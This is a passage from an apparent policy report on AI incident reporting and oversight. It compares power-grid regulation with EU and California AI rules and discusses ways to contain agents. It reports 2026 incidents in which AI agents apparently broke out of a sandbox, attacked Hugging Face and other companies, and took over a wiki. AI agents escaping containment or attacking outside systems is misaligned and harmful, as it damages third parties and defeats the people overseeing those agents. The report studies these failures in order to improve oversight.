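| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI informed the AI Office | Below the reporting threshold |
| "RubyGems" incident | OpenAI filed no formal report | Not known |

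A California emergency-services official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" of the state's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). None of the breakouts disclosed that summer triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In Europe, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not reported the RubyGems incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). The same article says the EU's AI Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

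It is also unclear whether the EU reporting duty covers models that a company uses only internally. The duty applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack had never been released. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this attack was reportable but that future attacks may not be. This is a serious gap because companies usually use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

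The EU's other powers are stronger. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Office prefers to start with informal talks. The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had only 36 people that summer. In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other companies. By 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

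NERC collects information on failures that did no harm. None of the monitoring outages it counted in 2024 cut off power to a customer, so a rule that covered only harmful failures would have missed them all. SB 53 requires little more than a date and a short summary, even for incidents that must be reported. Arnold and Llerena list what investigators of the July attack would need to know, including how OpenAI had built the sandbox, what instructions it gave the agents and how long it took to notice the breach. Investigators of the 2003 blackout had computer records and taped calls to answer such questions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

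Failures that arise between agents could be especially easy to miss. An article in Tech Policy Press criticises draft EU guidance on incident reports for assuming that one system causes one event. If harm arises only from the combined actions of many companies' agents, each company might have nothing to report.

Electricity regulators gained their powers slowly. NERC could not enforce its rules in 2003 and still had no authority over data centres in 2024, whereas the EU can already fine an AI company. But the EU lacks NERC's long experience of deciding which data to collect.

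### Narrower settings

Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents on a platform with shared rules, and agents on the open internet. More of the seven features exist in the first two settings:

| Feature | Power grids | One company's agents | One marketplace | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of stress | Several, each partial | Costs, errors and failed tasks | Prices and failed trades | None known |
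| Model that recordings can test | Yes, but often out of date | Partly, with full logs and repeated runs | Partly, if members share data | No |
| Failures listed in advance | Most ordinary ones | Many, if tools are restricted | Those within the market's rules | Few |
| Quick, bounded and reversible action | Usually | Yes, for work inside the company | Yes, before payments become final | Rarely |
| Separate protection | Usually | Possible with simple limits | Possible with the operator's limits | Depends on each owner |
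| Components that don't work around limits | Equipment yes, owners no | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Authority to demand data | Yes, with gaps | The company itself | The operator, through its rules | Regulators, in part |

The grid model probably fits a company's coding agents best. Reid and colleagues note that programs can check software work automatically and that errors show up quickly. Programmers also keep earlier versions of their code, so a company can undo a bad change as long as nobody outside has used it. In a marketplace, the operator could make actions reversible by holding each payment for a day, though this would slow trade.

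Full authority over the agents is not enough, however, since the agents that took over the German wiki and attacked Hugging Face all belonged to one company. The narrow setting offered protection only while the agents stayed inside it, so its boundary needs as much testing as the agents do.

Tomašev and colleagues would guard that boundary by having a person check actions before they affect the outside world. This is practical only for a small share of actions. If 10,000 agents each take ten outside actions a day and each check takes one minute, the company needs about 208 people working eight-hour days. If only 1 per cent of the actions need a check, it needs two or three people, but something other than a person has to identify those actions.
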